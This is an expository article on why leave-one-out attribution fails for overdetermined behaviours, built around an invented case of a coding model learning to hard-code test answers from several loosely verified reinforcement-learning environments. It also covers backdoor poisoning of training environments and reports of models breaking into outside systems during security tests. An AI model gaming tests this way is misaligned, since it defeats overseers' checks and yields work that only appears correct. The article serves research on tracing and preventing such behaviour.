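# Redundancy masking in leave-one-out attribution of overdetermined behaviors

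## What leave-one-out attribution measures and how redundancy defeats it

*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) describes training data attribution as measuring the influence of each training entity on some behavior of a model. An entity can be as small as a token (the word fragment that a language model reads) or as large as a whole domain of text. Leave-one-out attribution is the most direct way to measure this influence: a developer removes one item, retrains the model, and checks whether the behavior has changed. The method fails when several items produce the same behavior, because the remaining items sustain it after any single removal.

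### A case with two environments

An invented example with round numbers shows the failure. A developer trains a coding model by reinforcement learning. The model practises in a few hundred environments, each a family of tasks with a scoring rule, and training strengthens whatever scores well. In environment P the model writes functions that parse dates, and in environment Q it writes functions on matrices. Both score each attempt by running a few fixed tests, which a program can pass by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs from a list. No other environment accepts such hard-coded answers.

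After training, the model hard-codes its answer on 30% of a separate set of coding tasks. The developer suspects environment P and retrains without it, but the rate stays at 30%. Retraining with P but without Q also gives 30%. The hard-coding disappears only when the developer removes both environments, so removing one at a time makes it look as if neither contributed.

| Environments used in training | Rate of hard-coding | Fall from the full run |
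| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 30% | – |
| All except P | 30% | 0 points |
| All except Q | 30% | 0 points |
| All except P and Q | 0% | 30 points |

The numbers are made up, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) lists hard-coding solutions to the tests among the ways current AI agents cheat.

### How training comes to favor a hard-coded answer

The example relies on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines as fine-tuning a pretrained language model using rewards from automated checks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build environments, describe the training loop. The model receives a task and a set of allowed actions, such as running code or searching documents. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A verifier, usually a program that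 runs tests or a second model that grades against a rubric, scores the rollout, and that score is the reward. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the strategies behind high-scoring rollouts more likely. In coding, "environment" often means one repository with a single task, but here it means a family of tasks with a scoring rule.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, updates the model by comparing several attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt gets the same score provides no signal. Environment P can therefore teach hard-coding only if the model already tries it occasionally, and only on tasks where some of its other attempts fail. On those tasks, the hard-coded attempt scores higher than the failures, so the update makes hard-coding more likely.

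P's verifier can be an ordinary one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that builders of software-engineering environments usually mine public repositories for a reported issue and the fix that resolved it. The model starts with the code from before the fix and is rewarded for passing hidden tests that fail on that code and pass on the fixed code. A model can pass these tests without fixing the issue correctly, and one known way to do so is to special-case the test inputs.

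Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that such errors persist because a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it on every rollout, whereas random scoring errors average out over training. Zhang calls this a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task. The two-environment case adds the assumption that rewards for many different hard-coded programs build up one general habit. Under that assumption, a model trained without P still tries hard-coding in Q, earns reward for it, and receives updates that strengthen the habit. If Q supplies enough of those updates to bring the habit to its usual level, the final model behaves as if P had been included, which would explain the result in the table.

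*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested how common such verifiers are by asking language models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the issue. It used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 was the attacker and on 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. One accepted patch worked only for the literal file names that appeared in the test.

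Rajan also examined solutions that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 of them beside the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 60 to be wrong. One of the 60 was hard-coded to recognize the random seeds that the test used and return answers from a prepared table. A developer with several hundred environments should therefore expect more than one loose verifier. These results don't establish how many of those verifiers would teach the *same* habit, and Rajan makes no claim about the effects of training.

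The evidence on those effects is mixed. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, once with the original leaky tests as the reward and once with a much larger set of tests. After 400 training steps, the two versions differed by 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks. The model collected undeserved rewards at a constant rate from the first steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Since Zhang replaced the tests on all 250 tasks at once, redundancy among the leaky tasks can hardly explain the small difference. At this scale, the leaks seem to have had very little effect on what the model learned. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports the opposite for deliberately loosened verifiers. In every replication run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained against one of them lost true reward relative to a model trained on exact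 rewards. A loose verifier may therefore affect what a model learns, but only a comparison of training runs can show whether it did.

### Why developers look for the source

A developer who knows which environment taught a model a bad habit can repair that environment's verifier or drop the environment. In its 2026 assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic says that tracing a worrying behavior to its root cause identifies the parts of training that need attention. The blunter alternative is to stop using every suspect environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks on the company's higher-risk environments, some of which stayed out of use until staff could review them by hand. Leaving environments unused is expensive, since Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly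 put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000. The model may also miss useful skills that an environment with a flawed verifier can still teach.

Anthropic tried to find out why the model Claude Mythos 5 so readily explained away evidence that it was acting on the real internet, but could not identify a single root cause. Either many redundant causes or a cause that nobody thought to examine would produce that outcome.

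The flaws described so far are accidents caused by writing too few tests. A poisoned environment is one that somebody has altered deliberately, often to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. A backdoor is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), the attackers inserted 200 samples, about 2% of the training data on average, to make a model give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared. An attacker can poison an environment without access to the agent's rewards, as the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) does through the simulator in which the agent trains.

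For attribution, accidentally learned behaviors differ from planted ones mostly in how visible they are. Hard-coding appears in ordinary use, where the developer can count the cases. A backdoor appears only when its trigger is present, so a developer who does not know the trigger has no behavior to attribute. An attacker can also create redundancy by planting more samples than the attack needs.

### The score and its reference standard

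Let D be the full training set, i one item in it, and B the measured rate of the behavior after training. The leave-one-out score of i is

B(D) − B(D without i).

A positive score means the behavior weakens when the item is removed, and a negative score means it strengthens. Replacing the item with a set S gives the leave-group-out score, B(D) − B(D without S). *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses both definitions with the sign reversed, because the quantity it tracks is typically an error that training should reduce.

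In the invented case, P and Q each score 0, but the pair scores 30 points. These scores are consistent because the definitions don't require a group's score to equal the sum of its members' scores. Heo and colleagues make the same point about near-duplicate examples, where adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one.

The score also depends on how the developer measures B. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents can easily hard-code test cases, detects cheating with unit tests that the agent never saw, language model judges, and a check for edits to the test files. The judges worked very well on unambiguous cases, and the unseen tests improved detection only slightly. A measure that misses half of the hard-coded answers would roughly halve every score in the table above, and a small real effect could go undetected.

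Researchers treat retraining as the reference standard because it lets them build the model without the item and observe what it does. Heo and colleagues call leave-one-out retraining the conceptual gold standard. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the leave-one-out score, averaged over the randomness of training, as the average treatment effect of removing the item. A clinical trial estimates the same kind of quantity for a drug.

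The averaging is necessary because two training runs on identical data give different models when their random starting weights and data order differ. This variation, called seed noise, can hide the effect of removing a single item. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network on a data set about concrete, removing one example at a time. The outcomes of the different removals were noisy and so alike that predicted and actual effects showed almost no correlation. Averaging over a very large number of seeds revealed the signal.

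Because of those repetitions, the reference standard requires many training runs even at toy scale. To score 50 of 1,024 short text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example. A developer with 300 environments would need 301 full reinforcement learning runs for a single seed, and testing every pair would add another 44,850.

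Leave-one-out retraining takes so much computation that researchers use substitutes. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls thousands of leave-one-out runs prohibitive and instead retrains on random subsets of the data to check its estimates. Influence functions avoid most retraining by using gradients to estimate how the model would change if one item had slightly less weight. Faster estimates do not help with P and Q, however. Even a perfect estimate of P's leave-one-out score would be zero, because removing P alone does not change the behavior.

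### When every score is near zero

The hard-coding habit in the example is an overdetermined behavior, meaning that the training data contain more support for it than is needed to produce it. Redundancy masking occurs when the scores hide P's contribution because Q, which trains the same habit, is still in the data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the general problem that removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples stays in the data.

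*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) provides some experimental evidence. It introduces a benchmark that varies one property of a fine-tuning corpus at a time, and redundancy in the corpus lowered attribution performance. The benchmark tested whether a method ranked the known supporting examples first, so the finding concerns estimated scores and is not direct evidence about retraining.

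One source of a behavior can give rise to a second. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favor answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that did not. The habit spread to conversations without the personality. Many examples mentioning the creatures also turned up in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating examples, and OpenAI describes how rewarded rollouts can feed back into that stage. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it reports no run with only one of the two changes, so it is unknown whether each source alone would have sustained the behavior. If so, a leave-one-out test would have attributed the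 behavior to neither source.

Redundancy is only one reason an item might score near zero. The model may have learned nothing from the item, as apparently happened with Zhang's leaky tests. The behavior may come from a diluted cause, spread over so many items that each adds a real but very small amount. Or the item's effect may be sizable but still within seed noise.

Anthropic faced a version of this last difficulty when it trained Mythos 5 with and without a few environments designed to teach appropriate boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version, which its staff found more usable. After further experiments, the company is reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake. The second version also had changed rewards, so the comparison did not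 isolate the effect of the environments, but it still illustrates the risk of treating a small difference as none.

Suppose a developer removes each environment, one at a time, and every score is close to zero, even though the model plainly has the habit. What can the developer conclude about where the habit came from?

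## When theory predicts that every score is zero

A developer can learn very little from leave-one-out scores if the behavior is overdetermined. In that case, a simple model of how training data support a behavior predicts a score of exactly zero for every environment, flawed or sound. The model also predicts how many environments the developer would have to remove together before the behavior changed.

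### The threshold and the slack

Suppose that n items in the training data support a behavior. The behavior appears at full strength b when at least t of them are present, and not at all otherwise. Here t is the threshold, and n − t, the number of items beyond it, is the slack. Only the count matters, so the items are interchangeable.

Removing one supporting item leaves n − 1. If n is greater than t, n − 1 is still at least t, so the behavior keeps its full strength and the leave-one-out score is b − b = 0. Removing an item that never supported the behavior leaves the count at n, so that score is also zero. To end the behavior, the developer has to bring the count down to t − 1, which takes n − t + 1 removals, one more than the slack. The date and matrix environments P and Q are the smallest case, with n = 2, t = 1 and a slack of one.

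In a larger invented example, a developer trains a model in 40 environments, 8 of which share a verifier flaw that lets hard-coded answers pass. If training includes at least three of these eight (t = 3), the model hard-codes its answers on 40% of a separate set of tasks. Otherwise, it never does. Removing any one of the 40 environments leaves the rate at 40%. Even if the developer suspects the right eight and removes five of them, the rate stays at 40% because three remain. Removing a sixth brings it to zero.

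A wider search would hardly help. All 760,098 ways to remove between one and five of the 40 environments give a score of zero. Removing six ends the habit for only 28 of the 3,838,380 possible sets, so a developer who picked six environments at random would find such a set about once in 137,000 attempts.

The opposite experiment adds one suspect environment instead of removing one. The developer trains on the 32 sound environments plus a single flawed one and checks whether the habit appears. It doesn't, because the habit needs at least three flawed environments. This experiment would have worked on P and Q, where either environment was enough by itself, and leave-one-out works when the behavior needs all n items. When t lies strictly between 1 and n, both experiments give every environment a score of zero.

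| Threshold t, with 8 flawed environments | Rate with only one flawed environment | Fall after removing one of the eight | Removals needed to end the habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 0 points | 8 |
| 3 | 0% | 0 points | 6 |
| 8 | 0% | 40 points | 1 |

With t = 8, the sum of the scores is too high instead of too low. Each flawed environment scores the full 40 points, so the eight scores add up to 320 points, although the habit's rate is 40%.

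With t = 3, a flawed environment makes a difference only when exactly two of the other seven are present. Of the 128 possible combinations of those seven, 21 contain exactly two. Leave-one-out examines the single combination with all seven, and training on one flawed environment examines the single combination with none. (The Shapley value, an average over all orders of adding the items, takes in the cases between.)

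*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) makes the same observation about parts of a language model's input and internal representations. If two representations play an identical, critical role in a prediction and only one is needed, leave-one-out assigns zero to both. The paper adds that the method is especially uninformative when the outcome is all-or-nothing, as in the threshold model.

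Real environments differ in size and in how strongly they reward a flawed behavior. We can model this by giving each environment a weight and assuming that the behavior appears when the total weight present reaches T. If the weights of all the environments sum to W, removing one environment ends the behavior only when its weight exceeds W − T. One dominant environment can therefore have a nonzero leave-one-out score while smaller environments that reward the same behavior still score zero.

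### Interchangeable points and merely similar ones

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a version of this result for many groups of data at once. They study data valuation, which gives each training point a number so that a developer can keep the most valuable ones. In their model, the training set consists of r groups of m interchangeable points, and one point from a group is enough for the learner to handle that group's test cases. The error after training on a set S is the sum of the penalties ρⱼ for each group j with no points in S. In terms of thresholds, each group has n = m and t = 1.

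With all the data present, every group has a representative, so the error is zero. If one point is removed from a group of m ≥ 2 points, the other m − 1 still represent the group and the error stays at zero, so the removed point's leave-one-out value is 0 − 0 = 0. The same argument applies to every point in the training set, so they all get zero, although removing the whole of group j would raise the error by ρⱼ.

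Bai and Zhi state four idealizations behind the model:

- One point covers its whole group.
- The points in a group look identical to the learner and to the valuation method.
- All groups have the same size and cost.
- The correct answer varies between groups and never within one.

Bai and Zhi don't expect any of these assumptions to hold exactly on real data. The prediction of zero scores depends mostly on the first. The proof still works for groups of unequal size and cost, as long as each has at least two members. Bai and Zhi need equal sizes and costs for a different theorem, about how poorly a fixed ranking selects data.

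To relax the first idealization, they describe each point as its group's common direction plus noise of size η. A point whose group already has a representative is then worth at most cη², where c is a constant, while the first point from a new group is worth at least ρ − cη². In one of their simulations, the two values were 0.004 and 0.117. Halving η cuts the upper bound to a quarter if c stays the same. But the bound is less informative for leave-one-out than it looks, because c can grow with the number of other points present, and a leave-one-out test keeps all of them in. Bai and Zhi do not compute c.

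Small scores still produce a ranking, and the ranking can mislead. In a simulation with ten classes, Bai and Zhi trained a simple classifier on the ten points with the highest leave-one-out values. It reached 26% accuracy, compared with 60% when trained on ten random points. Results on real images were mixed. With an average of one training image per class, leave-one-out selection did much worse than random selection on photographs of pets (24% against 45%) and slightly better on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes (28% against 25%). These experiments tested the selection of useful training data, so they are only indirect evidence about tracing a behavior.

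A smaller example shows the danger of reading zero as "unnecessary". Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, train a small neural network on eight points in four clusters of three, two, two and one. The network misclassifies a cluster's test points only when all of that cluster's training points are gone, so only the point that is alone in its cluster has a nonzero leave-one-out value. Deleting the seven points with a value of zero would remove three of the four clusters from the training data.

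Even an exact copy of a test example can score close to zero. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers a test example that also appears in the training set. The copy ought to be the most influential item for that prediction, but if it lies away from the boundary between the classes, removing it may barely move the boundary. Partly for this reason, the paper rejects leave-one-out as a gold standard, while Heo and colleagues treat it as one. The disagreement is partly about what the standard is for. Retraining without an item correctly measures the effect of removing it, which is not what a developer looking for the source of a habit wants to know.

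Statisticians encountered this problem in regression decades earlier. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) trace the term "masking", where one outlier hides the impact of another, to work on outliers from 1980 and 1986. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) warns that any measure based on leaving out one observation may fail when several are influential, and recommends deleting groups of observations.

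*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much the slope of a regression line changes when a set of points S is removed. The change is W(S)/G(S), where W(S) adds up the pull of the removed points on the line and G(S) measures the spread of the points that remain. Each is a simple sum over points, but their ratio is not, because every removal shrinks G and so magnifies whatever imbalance the removals have already created. In the paper's five-point example, the point with the largest individual effect is not in the most influential set of three, and removing those three together flattens the line completely. Masking here lowers a point's rank without forcing its score to zero, so the exact zeros of the threshold model are the extreme form of a more general problem.

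### Influence functions on the plateau

A developer who cannot afford 41 full training runs may turn to influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics to modern machine learning. Let θ be the model's parameters after training on N examples, and give one example z slightly more weight in the training loss. The parameters then shift at the rate

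−H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) shows how the loss on z changes as the parameters change. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the average loss over the training set. Removing z changes its weight by −1/N, so the estimated shift in the parameters is H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)/N. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the behavior gives the estimated change in the behavior.

Influence functions use a gradient and a Hessian, both computed from the model trained on every example. The gradient depends on what that model has already learned, and the Hessian includes all the other examples. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. When they retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits without individual examples, the estimates closely matched the real changes. That accuracy does not solve the redundancy problem,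 and Brajovic and colleagues conclude that influence functions share the limits of leave-one-out.

In the 40-environment case, let each flawed environment have a weight between 0 and 1, and let the habit depend on the sum of the weights. The sum is 8 when every environment is present. An influence function measures the slope of the curve at 8, which is zero because the curve is flat from 8 down to 3. The drop below 3 can't be predicted from that slope.

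Adding up the scores of several environments, the usual way to score a group, doesn't reveal the drop either. For six flawed environments the sum is 6 × 0 = 0, although removing them ends the habit. Heo and colleagues trace this additivity to the first-order approximation. Their estimate adds a second-order term for how the behavior curves as the parameters change. If the behavior is completely flat around the trained model, that term is zero too, so the correction can help only if the behavior already curves there.

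On real data sets, summed estimates have done better than the threshold model would suggest. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared them with the actual effects of removing many kinds of groups. The rank correlations were between 0.8 and 1.0, though the estimates tended to be too small. A sum of zeros could not have ranked the groups, so the individual examples in those data sets must have kept some measurable influence. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) offers possible reasons why individual effects so often add up. It also identifies simple settings in which the sum misses the group's effect by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. How much redundancy distorts the estimates therefore depends on the data, and a developer cannot assume in advance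 that the distortion will be mild.

Influence functions can also give zero when retraining would not. *Integrated Influence* shows that, for a model trained on squared error, the formula contains the gap between an example's correct answer and the model's prediction, so an example that the model fits perfectly scores zero however much it affected training. Reinforcement learning with GRPO should have a close analogue. Once the model hard-codes on every attempt in a flawed environment, all the attempts earn the same reward and provide no gradient. An estimate computed from those final rollouts would be near zero even if that environment were the only source of the hard-coding. Retraining without that environment would reveal the cause, so the near-zero score is an estimation error and not an effect of redundancy.

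### Irrelevance, redundancy and dilution

Even a perfectly measured score near zero can come from irrelevance, redundancy or dilution. In the same setting, the effect would be diluted if all 40 environments rewarded hard-coding slightly and each added one percentage point to the final rate of 40%. Every leave-one-out score would then be one point, and the 40 scores would add up to the whole effect, whereas under redundancy they add up to zero.

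Removing progressively more data distinguishes the explanations. Suppose the developer knows the eight flawed environments and removes them one by one. Under redundancy, the rate stays at 40% for five removals and falls to zero at the sixth. Under dilution, it falls by one percentage point with each removal. A developer who does not know which environments are flawed can remove environments at random and average the results over many selections. The following rates come from the two invented cases and from a third, in which the habit arose before this stage of training and none of the 40 environments matters.

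| Environments removed at random | Redundancy (8 flawed, t = 3) | Dilution (1 point each) | Irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 35% | 20% | 40% |
| 30 | 12% | 10% | 40% |
| 35 | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

As environments are removed, redundancy produces a plateau and then a fall in the rate, whereas dilution produces a steady decline. Random removal rounds off the edge of the plateau, because some runs lose six flawed environments sooner than others. Even so, with 20 environments removed, about 88% of the redundant runs keep the full 40% rate and the rest drop to zero, whereas under dilution every run lands near 20%. The developer cannot distinguish redundancy from irrelevance early in the curve, because the rate is still 40% in both cases with ten environments removed, and so has to keep removing data until the behavior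 falls or the data run out.

The shape of the curve also depends on what replaces the removed data. Suppose the developer removes 20 environments and keeps the total amount of training constant by visiting the other 20 twice as often. If each visit contributes equally, a diluted cause stays as strong as before, and its curve shows a false plateau. The extra visits can also compensate for removed environments when causes are redundant, if the threshold depends on the number of rewarded attempts rather than the number of environments. The developer can avoid this problem by replacing the removed environments with ones known to be sound, or by shortening training in proportion, though a shorter run may change the behavior for other reasons.

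### How many runs a small score needs

Seed noise makes a diluted cause hard to distinguish from an irrelevant one. Suppose that training runs on identical data differ in their rate of hard-coding with a standard deviation of 0.10, or ten percentage points. The developer trains R models with an environment and R models without it, and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is 0.10 × √(2/R). To place an effect of 0.01 two standard errors from zero, the developer needs

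0.01 = 2 × 0.10 × √(2/R), which gives R = 800.

That is 800 runs in each arm. Every environment can share the same full-data runs as a baseline, so testing all 40 takes 41 × 800 = 32,800 runs. This is optimistic, because with 800 runs per arm, the measured effect of a real one-point contribution falls short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,600 runs per arm.

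*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the general rule that the number of models needed grows at least with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes at least four times as many runs. Experiments have run into the same limit. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the agreement between predicted and retrained effects dropped significantly when the test removed only one data point, which suggests that the true effect was itself hard to measure. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that randomness in single runs made the signal too weak to compare models differing in one example, so its experiments used 400 models trained on random subsets instead.

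Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. For each seed in its leave-one-out test, *LoRIF* used the same starting weights and data order for the full run and the reduced runs. It deleted the chosen example from its original batch without shifting the later batches. Much of the noise then affects both runs in a pair alike and cancels in the difference. If the outcomes of paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, the 800 pairs in the calculation above would fall to 80. Reinforcement learning probably gains less from pairing, because the model produces its own attempts. A small early difference changes those attempts, which change the next update, and the two runs may soon have little in common.

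More runs eventually reveal a diluted cause but not a redundant one, whose average score only gets closer to zero. They can even produce false leads, because about 5% of scores will fall more than two standard errors from zero by chance. About two of the 40 environments would therefore look significant even though none has an individual effect. Since 32 of the 40 are sound, those two would most likely be sound.

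The scores stay close to zero even if the threshold is less abrupt. Let k be the number of flawed environments present, and suppose the rate follows the smooth curve 0.40/(1 + e^(−2(k − 2.5))), which rises steeply between two and three. Removing one of the eight lowers the rate by about 0.004 percentage points. At the same level of seed noise, about 44 million runs in each arm would be needed to place that effect two standard errors from zero. With the original sharp threshold, removing six of the eight flawed environments changes the rate by 40 points, which is 2.8 standard errors from zero with a single run in each arm.

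## What a zero score says about causation

In the 40-environment case, any three of the eight flawed environments are enough to make the model hard-code its answers, and every environment has a leave-one-out score of zero. Taken at face value, the scores mean that no environment caused the hard-coding. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied the same puzzle in cases where two people each do enough to cause the same harm.

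### Two marksmen and the but-for test

Two marksmen fire at a prisoner, and both bullets reach his heart at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would still have died if only one of them had fired. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither shot caused the death.

Lawyers call this the but-for test. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where one person sues another for a wrong such as negligence. Leave-one-out attribution applies the same test experimentally.

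The legal version differs only in correcting the careless conduct instead of deleting it. As Robertson (2009) explains it, the lawyer imagines that the defendant had acted just carefully enough, changes nothing else, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped injury. The equivalent for environment P would be to repair the verifier and keep the tasks. Deleting P also removes any useful skills that its tasks taught, so repair and deletion can give different scores.

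The philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on the same kind of dependence. According to the summary in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2000), C causes E if a chain of events links them and each event depends on the one before. In the marksmen example, each bullet's arrival depends on its shot, but the death depends on neither arrival, so neither chain connects a shot to the death. Lewis's original 1973 paper set aside symmetrical cases like this one because he had no firm opinion about them. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) conceded that the simplest counterfactual analysis obviously fails when causes are redundant.

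Andreas and Günther (2022) point out that accounts in Lewis's tradition treat dependence as sufficient for causation. Philosophers dispute whether it is also necessary. A positive leave-one-out score that clearly exceeds seed noise therefore identifies a cause on any of these accounts, but a score of zero does not settle whether the removed item is a cause.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

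The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test in 1985. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie, and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. In Halpern's formal version, A is a cause of B if some set of events that actually occurred, including A, is sufficient for B, and the same set without A is not. Both marksmen's shots pass this test because each is sufficient by itself.

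In the 40-environment case, any three of the eight flawed environments are sufficient to produce the habit, and each is necessary to its set because two are not enough. There are 56 such sets, and each flawed environment belongs to 21 of them. A sound environment is never necessary to a sufficient set, since the set would produce the habit without it. Wright's test therefore separates the flawed environments from the 32 sound ones, which the leave-one-out scores could not do.

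Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on the subject, and judge that no critic had undermined its central thrust. Some practicing lawyers remain wary. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that looser tests let a court find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm. Each of the eight flawed environments fits that description, because removing it alone changes nothing and training on it without the other seven doesn't produce the habit. But a rule that counts none of the eight as a cause leaves the habit unexplained.

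Halpern raises a different objection, that Wright's test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking still look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire a cause of the death. Wright answers that the poison causes the death only if Pamela is alive when it takes effect. *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a later defense of the test, develops a notion of causal sufficiency meant to be stricter than empirical sufficiency.

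Training can produce the same situation. Suppose a model trains first in P and then in Q, and by the time it reaches Q it hard-codes on every attempt, which leaves GRPO with no signal. The model learned nothing in Q, although it would have learned the habit there without P. Removing P, Q or both gives the same results as if the model had learned the habit in both environments. A developer would have to look at the record of updates to tell the two cases apart.

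### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's definition handles both simultaneous causes and causes that come too late. It starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. In simplified form, an item is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

1. The item was present and the effect occurred.
2. Under some permitted change to the rest, the effect disappears without the item and persists with it. It must also persist if one makes only part of the change, or resets the events between item and effect to what actually happened.
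3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

Each of the eight flawed environments is a cause of the habit because it meets all three conditions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The first holds because the environment was present and the model hard-codes. If five of the other seven are removed, the three that remain are enough for the habit, but also removing the environment in question leaves two, which are not enough. The habit would also remain if fewer than five of the others were removed, so the second condition holds. The third holds because a single environment has no superfluous part. The sound environments are not causes, because no change to the rest makes the habit depend on them. Wright's test gives the same results. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) shows that a version of that test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that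 hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples.

When P comes before Q, the definition counts P as a cause of the habit but not Q, provided that the model has a variable for the updates Q produces. Q actually produced no updates. P passes because the habit depends on P when Q's updates are held at none. With P removed, the habit depends on Q, but if we also hold Q's updates at none, the habit disappears even with Q present, so Q fails the second condition.

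*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes the second condition stricter by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. That rules out removing five environments to test a sixth, so no flawed environment is a cause by itself. The cause is a smallest set whose joint removal ends the habit, which makes each of the 28 sets of six flawed environments a joint cause. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause" and notes that these parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes.

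Whether something counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables. Suppose that one environment contains eight flawed tasks, another contains three, and the habit needs at least six to appear. If the developer can only keep or drop whole environments, the smaller one is never a cause, because the larger one is enough to produce the habit by itself and the smaller one can't produce it alone. If the developer can drop single tasks, the smaller environment becomes a cause. When only four of the larger environment's tasks are kept, the habit appears with the smaller environment's three tasks and disappears without them. Halpern uses the same numbers for two blocs of voters. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better.

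### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility,

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that makes the item critical, so that the effect depends on it. An item that is not a cause has degree 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each voter on the winning side has degree 1.

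A flawed environment in the 40-environment case also has k = 5, so its degree of responsibility is 1/6. With n interchangeable supporting items and a threshold of t, k equals the slack, n − t, and each item's degree of responsibility is 1/(n − t + 1). P and Q each have a degree of 1/2.

These degrees work better as a measure of redundancy than as shares of a whole, which would sum to 1. The degrees of the eight flawed environments sum to 8/6, and they would sum to 8 if the habit needed all eight. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure how many simultaneous failures a system can tolerate. A degree of 1/6 means that the habit would survive the removal of any five environments.

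Halpern admits that the formula is naive and mentions alternatives. One is 1/2ᵏ, which would give each flawed environment 1/32. Another counts how many different changes make the item critical. Halpern cites psychological research suggesting that people consider this number when they assign responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern prove that k can be hard to compute for general causal models, even for someone who knows the whole model. A developer usually doesn't know the model and has to learn about it from training runs. The calculation for the 40 environments is easy only because the example assumes a known threshold and interchangeable flawed environments.

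### How outliers hide each other in regression

In regression, a small data set is enough to show masking. Fit a straight line through the origin to six points. The slope of the best line is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Four ordinary points, (1, −1), (−1, 1), (2, −2) and (−2, 2), lie exactly on the line y = −x. Two outliers, A at (10, 10) and B at (10, 12), lie far from the others and close together. With all six points, the slope is

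(−10 + 100 + 120)/(10 + 100 + 100) = 1.

| Points removed | Slope | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | – |
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| (2, −2) | 1.04 | +0.04 |
| A and B | −1.00 | −2.00 |

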